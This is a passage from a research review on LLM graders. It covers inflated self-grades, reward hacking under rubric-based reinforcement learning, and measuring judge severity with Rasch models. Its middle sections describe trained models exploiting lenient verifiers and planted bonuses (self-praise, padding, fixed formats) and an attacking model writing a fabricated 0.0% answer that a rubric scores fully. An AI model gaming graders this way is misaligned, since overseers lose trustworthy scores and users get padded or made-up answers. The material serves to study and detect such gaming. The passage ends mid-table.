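Grader X is the most accurate of the three, but it accepts the same two mistakes as the agent, answers 7 and 8, so nothing changes. Grader Y makes more errors, but on different answers, so it removes both mistakes but also one good memory. If the check could also restore rejected answers, grader X would bring back 5 and 6 and reduce the share of wrong memories to a quarter, but the agent would still trust 7 and 8.

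The same result follows from a little algebra. Let ν be the second grader's error, and mix the two grades with a weight of α on the second. The error of the mixture is

(1 − α)b + αν.

If the two graders always make the same error, ν equals b and the mixture's error is still b, whatever the weight α. If ν is half of b, the error shrinks to (1 − α/2)b. Combining graders can therefore still reduce the error when they share only some of their errors.

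To test this, Asadolahi and colleagues had several graders check 300 factual answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. The self-grader had accepted 144 of the answers, of which only 15 were right. Each check could only lower a stored grade. All the figures below are correlations:

| Second grader | Its grades with the truth | Its errors with the self-grader's errors | Stored grades with the truth after the check |
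|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.22 |
| Same model, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Grader that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Averaging three models helped little, because it cancels only the errors that the models don't share. When all three agreed on a verdict, they were right 21% of the time. The grader that looked up evidence did far better than the others.

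However, that grader was better in both respects. GPT-5.4's errors followed the self-grader's, but its grades also tracked the truth poorly, and either weakness could explain its small effect. No grader in the test was like grader X in the example, whose grades tracked the truth closely but shared the self-grader's errors. The algebra supports the need for independent errors, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of independence from that of accuracy.

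Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a correction on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. A program runs each query and compares the result with that of a reference query, which the agent never sees. The correction lowered the stored grade if a query crashed, timed out, gave different results when run twice or returned nothing where the question called for an answer. It also lowered the grade if the query searched for a name that the question did not mention, a sign that the agent had copied it from another case.

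| Agent | First run (%) | Second run (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Memory with self-grades | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

Inflated grades reduced the benefit of memory, but memory with inflated grades was still slightly better than no memory. The gain from the correction was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and the 95% interval for the smaller gain was 0.2 to 3.6, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

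The checks missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries they flagged were wrong. A mistaken flag does harm by lowering the grade of a good memory. If this harm is as large as the benefit of lowering a bad memory's grade, the correction helps whenever more than half of the flags are right.

### When the check is missing

These failures confirm that self-grades can be inflated even when a task has a right answer. A program could check the IFEval instructions, the mathematics problems and the database queries, yet self-grading failed on all three. A right answer helps only if the training or the agent uses it, as a control in Zhou's mathematics experiment shows. Training on the model's own verdicts had left accuracy flat, but the same method with an exact-match reward raised it by 3 points and left the model's acceptance of its answers almost unchanged.

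Researchers could also detect these failures because the tasks had answer keys. Rewards rose under both the always-yes verifier and the majority vote, and only checking against the answer keys showed that accuracy was falling. A summary may have no answer key. In the essay study, Pan and colleagues needed three people to read each of the 460 revised drafts from each model to find out whether the judge's marks were inflated.

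The remedies are also much less effective on tasks such as summarisation. Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, which rules out most summaries. Training a verifier on known verdicts requires agreement about the right verdict. A program could flag a summary that names a person or a date missing from the article, much as the BIRD checks flagged unfamiliar names. But it could not determine whether a summary of a bridge vote should have mentioned the ferry closure.

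Even a checkable task can have an ambiguous part that the score leaves out. Dash and colleagues describe a request for two science fiction books, followed by a set closing phrase. A response lists *1984* and *Brave New World*. The program counts two books, finds the phrase and passes the response, while an LLM judge might reject it because many people class both novels as political fiction. The IFEval score doesn't measure whether the books count as science fiction.

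The error-independence condition is also harder to apply to summaries, because it assumes that each answer has a true value from which to measure errors. An experimenter could use the average mark of a reference panel instead. But if two graders both mark thorough, clumsy summaries lower than the panel does, they may share a blind spot or a preference for fluent writing that some panel members also hold.

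## How models learn to satisfy an outside metric or rubric

A model that can't set its own reward can still learn to write whatever an outside grader scores highly, even if the writing gets no better. Researchers saw this problem first with ROUGE and then with graders trained on people's preferences, before they began using rubrics as rewards.

### From ROUGE to human preferences

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher used reinforcement learning to raise a summariser's ROUGE score. Stiennon and colleagues credit them with noticing that a higher ROUGE score didn't consistently mean better summaries.

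Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. It learned from about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model gives each summary a score, r, and predicts that a person will prefer summary A to summary B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point means a predicted preference of 73%. The researchers then trained a summariser with the reward

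r − β log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to the summary, and p_old is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The subtracted term discourages summaries very unlike those the original model wrote, because the reward model has seen few like them and may misjudge them. A smaller β allows the summariser to pursue the score harder.

Stiennon and colleagues varied β to produce a series of summarisers and had labellers compare their output with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This test used an early reward model, so the decline may begin at a different point with later ones.

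In a simpler test, the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Labellers' approval peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, when the score was ROUGE than when it came from any of the reward models.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summarisers improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of summary pairs from models trained only to imitate the references, but on about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human preferences, no better than chance. Better summaries may be harder to tell apart, but the reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs. How well a score agrees with people on existing summaries is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on summaries from a newly trained model.

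Length accounts for some of the improvement. Labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate references. The reward model was also biased towards longer text. When labellers edited a summary in a way that both improved and shortened it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Still, a longer summary can cover more of a post, so part of the benefit of length may be real.

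### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric reward works like the checklist rewards of Dash and colleagues, with an LLM judge as verifier, but its criteria can have different weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from rubric rewards. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models.

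Each criterion k has a weight, w_k, which is positive for a desirable feature and negative for a fault. Write g_k = 1 if the verifier says that the criterion describes the response, and g_k = 0 if not. The reward is

R = [Σ w_k g_k over positive weights + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over negative weights] / Σ |w_k|.

Suppose a rubric for the bridge article gives 3 points for reporting the council's approval, 2 for the cost, and −1 for including the writer's own opinion. A summary that reports the approval, omits the cost and contains no opinion earns (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or 0.67. Mahmoud and colleagues used data in which all the weights were positive, so a rubric could penalise a fault only by rewarding its absence, with a criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements".

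Qwen2.5-7B was trained on medical and science questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question without seeing the rubric, and training made responses that scored above the group's average more likely. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and relatively weak verifier, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses from the same runs against the same rubrics, so any difference between the verifier's score and the panel's comes from how each applied the rubric. The panel's grades were not used in the reward. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and mostly erred by being too generous. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected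 4.4%.

### The exploitation rate

As a model's reward rises, some of the newly earned credit is deserved and some is not. Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the model saved 25 training steps apart. Their exploitation rate covers only the criteria that the verifier accepts in the newer version's response but did not accept in the older one's:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits.

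Here is an invented example for the bridge article:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, older version | Verifier, newer version | Panel judges accepting it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the vote | 4 | No credit | Credit | 3 |
| Gives the cost | 3 | Credit | Credit | 3 |
| Explains why the ferry will close | 2 | No credit | Credit | 0 |
| Says when work will start | 2 | No credit | Credit | 1 |

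The new credits have a total weight of 8. The ferry criterion is the only one that all three panel judges reject, so the rate is 2/8, or 25%. If two rejections were enough, the start date would count too and the rate would be 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
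| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models were no better protected. With the weak verifier in medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their responses higher overall.

The undeserved share of new credit can rise even if the amount of undeserved credit doesn't. Suppose an early version earns 60 points of deserved new credit and 40 points of undeserved new credit, and a later version earns 20 and 40. The undeserved share rises from 40% to 67% only because real improvements have become rarer.

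The panel's scores are a more direct measure of the responses. In medicine, training with the weak verifier raised the panel's score from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but it then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the verifier's own score kept rising. The weak verifier helped the model improve for only about half of the training.

The result was similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians but applied by a language model, GPT-4.1. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

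Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the verifier's mistake:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** A criterion asks for the vote and the cost, and the verifier accepts a summary that gives only the vote.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** A criterion asks the summary to say that the ferry will close, and the verifier infers this from other details.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** A criterion asks for the cost of the bridge, and the verifier accepts a general remark about the council's budget.

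The verifiers had instructions to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so clearer instructions might not stop them from accepting criteria that are only partly met. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were similar. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of checking against a rubric. However, GPT-5.4 described every mistake and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so some of the similarity may come from how those models describe errors.

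### Checking the panel against experts

The panel consists of language models too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as pass or fail. The table gives the average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
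| Individual panel judges | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Panel, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with the experts more than the weak verifier did, which supports using the panel to check that verifier. But the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. When the panel rejects a criterion that the strong verifier accepts, these figures give little reason to trust the panel over the verifier. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits counted as exploitation under the strong verifier may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

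The experts had marked responses by older GPT-4 models to other questions, with other rubrics. They did not mark responses by the trained models, so the comparison shows how well the panel grades in general, but not how well it grades responses from models trained to score well with a verifier.

### When the rubric omits what matters

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can reward a worse response if the rubric leaves out something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the original model on 500 questions. The three panel judges chose between the responses twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

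The judges working without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

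Suppose a rubric for the bridge article gives 3 points each for mentioning the vote, the cost and the ferry closure, and 1 point for having no false statements. A short, accurate summary that mentions only the vote scores 4/10. A long one that covers all three but adds a false claim about the mayor scores 9/10, even though the verifier applies every criterion correctly.

Training changed the medical responses in much this way. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these changes are correlated and don't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline.

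The "rubric-free" judges who preferred the original model had no rubric for the particular question, but their prompt listed general criteria, including conciseness. It also told them to mark a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction favours the original model if the trained model's longer responses contain more errors.

The scale for factual correctness counted errors without allowing for length. A response with one or two false claims was supposed to get 5, and one with three or four was supposed to get 3. A response with one false claim in ten would therefore score higher than one with three in thirty, despite the same error rate. In the study, responses that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Part of the fall in factual correctness scores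 may therefore be due to longer responses.

Mahmoud and colleagues do not report which of the two models' responses people preferred. Their experiment shows that changing the instructions can reverse the same judges' preference, but it does not show which preference patients or doctors would share. Even so, a fall of nearly three points in conciseness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

A stronger verifier reduced the loss of quality. When one judge rated overall quality without the rubric, scores fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

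On HealthBench questions, the medical model trained with the strong verifier lost only 0.24 points overall. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the milder effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding faults. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, and the judges giving these ratings did not see them, so the smaller fall is more likely due to the difference in questions. Training another model on rubrics with heavier penalties for faults would test the rubric explanation directly.

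### The self-internalisation gap

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no panel. They put the rubric into the prompt of the model in training and had it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable those responses were under the same model, both with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalisation gap is

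Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with),

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The gap is log(0.25/0.5), or −0.69. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.4, the gap shrinks to −0.22. A gap near zero means that the model writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

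Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, although the benefit was modest. Across three model sizes, the version with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for the version chosen by the verifier's score.

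The gap measures how closely a model's writing resembles writing guided by the rubric, so it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

In the same test, the panel gave the original medical model's responses 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. After training with the weak verifier, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The original model could already meet most of the criteria when it saw them, so much of what it had to learn was which criteria to expect.

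### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge may have several biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this difficulty by adding a bias themselves. Their reward was

rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. They tested four kinds of feature: particular words, a warm tone, a fixed format and praise for the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on both instruction-following tasks and medical questions, making eight runs.

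The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. Wang and colleagues dated the start of this to the point when the full reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring responses.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset, instruction following | Onset, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | None | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
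| Fixed format | Step 301 | None |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

These steps are approximate. Across twelve choices of threshold, the onset for format ranged from step 301 to step 443, though most of the other ranges were much narrower.

The bonuses lowered real performance. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and with a bonus for a warm tone only to 43.2, so the model lost most of the improvement. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below the original. Because the bonus was the planned difference between these runs, the results are stronger evidence of cause than the correlations in the Scale AI study.

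Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared in good responses. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common among successful responses than unsuccessful ones. The two self-praise runs had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and exploitation began latest in them. The three runs in which it began before step 120 had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. Ordinary training on the task may make a feature that accompanies good work more common, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the model produced the feature too rarely to discover that it was rewarded.

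Five of the researchers checked by hand whether the features were visible in 120 responses and agreed closely (alpha of 0.90). They did not judge answer quality in this check, so the evidence of decline comes from automated scores. The experiment also used a single small model and a large, deliberate bonus. When the researchers tried other bonuses, of 0.3 and 1.0, features with lower odds ratios still took longer to emerge.

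Exploitation can be hard to spot one response at a time. A monitoring model that read samples from each stage of training separately missed it in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early and late responses detected it in all six, usually within or close to the range when it was estimated to have begun.

### Rubric dropout and the overclaim fraction

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving Scale AI, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, both the verifier and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' responses to questions from outside the training data.

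Their overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the verifier accepts and the stronger judge rejects. In the bridge table above, the verifier credits the newer version with all four criteria. If the stronger judge rejects the ferry and start-date criteria, the overclaim fraction is 2/4, or 50%. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes credits that the model earned long ago.

If the underclaim fraction is the share of criteria that only the stronger judge accepts, then

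verifier's pass rate − stronger judge's pass rate = overclaim − underclaim.

For the largest medical model at step 600, without dropout, the verifier's score was 39 points higher than the stronger judge's (87.7 against 48.7). Measured against that judge, almost all of the verifier's errors were generous. Generous errors added 41.5 points to its score, and harsh ones removed 2.5.

Yang and colleagues draw conclusions from changes in the gap between the judges' scores rather than its size, because a large gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. If a judge were always 30 points stricter than the verifier, its score would still rise whenever the verifier's did. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

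A judge's strictness can also depend on the kind of writing. If the stronger judge marked lists especially harshly, and training produced more lists, its scores could fall even if the responses were no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a shifting bias could mislead them. Still, the responses themselves suggest a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the science responses ran to the length limit.

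Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 responses to a question face the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. The idea is that a stock layout that satisfies "well organised" no longer pays at every step. The table gives average results for the largest model between steps 400 and 600:

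| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score (%) | Medicine: overclaim (%) | Science: stronger judge's score (%) | Science: overclaim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

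The gains in medicine are less certain than those in science. Nearly every setting had only one training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the middle-sized medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the single run without dropout. This three-point difference between runs with identical settings is larger than the two-point gain in the table. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but they report no human ratings to confirm it.

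It is also unclear why dropout would help. The paper shows that randomly removing criteria shrinks the average push towards each one by the same proportion, so it doesn't favour real improvements over shortcuts. Any benefit would have to come from the added noise, which is greatest for responses whose advantage comes from a single criterion. The paper offers this explanation only as an intuition.

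Near-duplicate criteria can weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the score from the stronger judge by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, in an earlier pair of runs with the middle-sized medical model, the ordinary method did better, by 26.2% to 25.1%.

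### Flaws in rubrics written by models

Dropout changes which criteria count at a given step, but it can't correct a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. Developers often have language models write rubrics, because training may need thousands of them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence.

One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, treating a lack of evidence as proof of no effect. A response that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response explaining that the evidence gave no answer scored 36.

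A summary rubric could contain the same kind of flaw. If an article says that a bridge's cost is still unknown, a rubric that awards points for stating the cost rewards a made-up figure.

Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Another model, Claude Opus 5, read each rubric and wrote a response designed to score well. The researchers counted the rubric as exploited if two conditions held:

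- the response scored at least as high as a prepared honest answer;
- a model acting as checker found that it broke a written record of what the evidence allowed.

By this measure, between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics were exploitable. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the written records were never exploited on those questions, so the questions did not make exploitation unavoidable.

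These figures don't predict how often ordinary training would exploit a rubric. The attacking model could read the rubric, whereas the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained could learn about it only through rewards. Training might not lead a model to exploit the same flaws, and it might lead the model to exploit others that the attacker missed.

The rates also depend heavily on the checker. Models decided whether each response broke the written records, which one of the researchers had inspected and revised by hand. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, responses and scores fixed and changed only the checker's configuration. The share of exploited rubrics was 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% under the three configurations. The second and third checkers also flagged all 15 responses that the first had flagged. But all three relied on the same written records and could have repeated any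 mistakes in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

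## Measuring how lenient a grader is

A correlation with human marks can't show whether a grader is lenient. Correlation depends only on how far each mark lies from the grader's own average, so adding one point to every mark leaves it unchanged. Suppose people give four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, even though the judge marks every summary one point higher than people do.

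Two graders can have the same correlation with human marks and still differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark the same 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53 with the human marks, but Sonnet's marks averaged 189 points below the human ones and Llama's averaged 40 below.

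Some measures of agreement change when one grader is stricter than another. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, usually falls, but it doesn't show which grader is stricter. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a kappa of 0.38, although Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human average and Llama 4 Maverick 40 points below it.

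If all the graders have marked the same summaries, their average marks show who is stricter. Often, though, they have marked different batches, so a grader who averages 4.2 may be more lenient than one who averages 3.6, or may have received better summaries. To separate the two explanations, researchers need some overlap between the batches and a statistical model.

### The many-facet Rasch model

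The usual choice in educational testing is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 to separate an examiner's severity from a candidate's ability. A facet is anything that systematically affects a mark. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied the model to the *SummEval* summaries, with this equation:

log [P(mark c + 1) / P(mark c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

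The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the next higher mark instead of mark c. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the summary;
- ρ, the severity of the rater;
- δ, the severity of the dimension, meaning how hard it is to earn high marks for coherence, for example;
- τ_c, the threshold, meaning how hard it is to move from mark c to the next one.

One extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher mark by e, or about 2.7. If a rater is equally likely to give a summary 3 or 4, a rater one unit stricter is 2.7 times as likely to give it 3 as 4. With invented thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an average summary would receive the five marks with these probabilities:

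| Mark | Average rater (%) | Rater one unit stricter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 26 |
| 2 | 24 | 42 |
| 3 | 40 | 26 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Making a grader more severe lowers one summary's average mark from 3.0 to 2.1. For a summary three units better, the same increase in severity lowers the average mark only from 4.8 to 4.5, because most of its marks are already at the top of the scale. The difference between two graders' average marks can therefore understate their difference in severity when the summaries are very good or very bad.

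The equation determines only relative severity. Adding 2 to the quality of every summary and 2 to the severity of every rater leaves the right side unchanged, so we can't tell from the marks alone whether the summaries are excellent and the raters strict, or the summaries mediocre and the raters lenient. Cong and colleagues resolve this by setting the average severity to zero. A panel of raters who are all too generous then still has an average severity of zero, and its least generous member looks strict.

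Detecting leniency shared by the whole panel requires a standard from outside it. Sunkavalli added the human marks to the model as if they came from one more rater and fixed that rater's severity at zero. Each judge's severity is then measured relative to the human marks, and is only as trustworthy as those marks. Cong and colleagues fitted separate models to the human and LLM marks, so the two sets of severities can't show which group was more lenient.

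### Twelve judges and two trained raters

The Brazilian essays were practice answers for the country's national secondary-school exam, which scores five skills from 0 to 200 each. Every judge marked every essay three times. The judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3) to 189 points below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Their correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56.

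The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the data don't identify the markers. The zero point is therefore uncertain, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on it.

Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays on four tasks, each marked by two trained human raters. The gap between the strictest and most lenient of 11 judges was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two raters' averages differed by about 1%. The gap between the extremes of 11 judges tends to be larger than the gap between two raters even if both groups vary equally, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for this. By that measure, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

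Nearly all the judges were too strict. All 11 gave lower marks than the trained raters on all four English tasks, as did 11 of the 12 on the Brazilian essays. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini marked conference papers more than two points out of ten too high in Huang and Zhou's study. Leniency measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

A judge's severity depends on the rubric's format and wording, even when the essays are the same. When the judges gave one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, with some becoming harsher and others more lenient. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in much the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56).

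A new version of a judge can also change the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than its predecessor. A developer who switched judges during a project could mistake such a shift for a change in the quality of the work. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would reliably have revealed four of the five shifts in the study. The smallest shift, 19 points, would have needed about 100 essays.

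### When one severity isn't enough

In the basic Rasch model, each rater is equally severe on all work. But on the Brazilian essays, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth.

Some of this pattern comes from errors in the human marks. An essay is more likely to land in the top fifth if its marker was unusually generous, so a fair judge will tend to give that group lower marks than the marker did. Sunkavalli tested this on the English essays by sorting them by one person's marks and comparing the judges' marks with the other person's. The judges still marked weak essays more leniently than strong ones on two of the four tasks. There was no such pattern on another task, and it reversed on the last.

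Correcting for a judge's average severity still helps. People mark a small set of anchor essays, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on them from its later marks. On essays outside the anchor set, this reduced the judges' root-mean-square error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. More anchors could not remove the remaining error, because the gap between the judges' marks and the human marks also varied from essay to essay. Averaging repeated marks from the same judge made the marks more consistent but did not change the judge's severity.

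The correction matters most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, taking the human marks as correct. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed another 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges was fit to make pass/fail decisions alone, even after correction.

### Which summaries are hard to judge

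Cong and colleagues used the Rasch model to find the disagreements that remain after allowing for severity. They had 17 judge models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters mark the 1,600 *SummEval* summaries on the original four dimensions. They then fitted one Rasch model to these marks and another to the marks of the eight human raters.

The fitted model predicts a mark for every rater, summary and dimension. If it predicts 3.8 and the rater gives 2, the difference is −1.8. Cong and colleagues define residual hardness as the average of these differences across a group of raters, ignoring their signs. A bad summary can have low residual hardness if everyone marks it as the model predicts.

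The quality estimates from the human and LLM marks had a correlation of 0.37. For residual hardness, measured for each summary on each dimension, the correlation was only 0.15. The mismatch was greatest on consistency and coherence:

| Dimension | Hard for people (%) | Hard for LLM judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8 | 74.7 |
| Coherence | 57.3 | 34.8 |
| Relevance | 43.0 | 41.6 |
| Fluency | 48.9 | 48.9 |

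"Hard" here means above the group's median, so half of all cases are hard for each group by definition. The table therefore shows where each group has difficulty, but not which group has more. Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for LLM judges because it requires checking each claim against the article, while coherence leaves people more room to apply different standards.

The human group combined the three experts with the five crowd workers, whose average marks barely correlated with the experts'. When Cong and colleagues compared the experts alone with the seven largest judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for residual hardness. The low hardness correlation may be partly due to noise, since an average over three experts is an unreliable measure of how hard a case is. But noise alone would not explain why consistency again looked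 harder for the LLM judges, by 26 percentage points.

Residual hardness can reflect a poor fit of the model as well as real difficulty. It is useful for identifying cases where correcting a judge's severity is unlikely to be enough. Cong and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for LLM judges, using features such as the words, numbers and lengths of the article and summary. It ranked a randomly chosen case of this kind above a randomly chosen other case 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The program might help a developer decide which summaries to send to a person first, but it would miss many of the cases that LLM judges find hard and people find easy.

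### Effects of the numbers on the scale

Adding one to every mark leaves a correlation unchanged, but telling a judge to use a scale that starts one point higher can change it considerably. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small open models mark *SummEval* summaries on a five-point scale with four different numberings. The table shows rank correlations with the human marks for coherence:

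| Lowest and highest mark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
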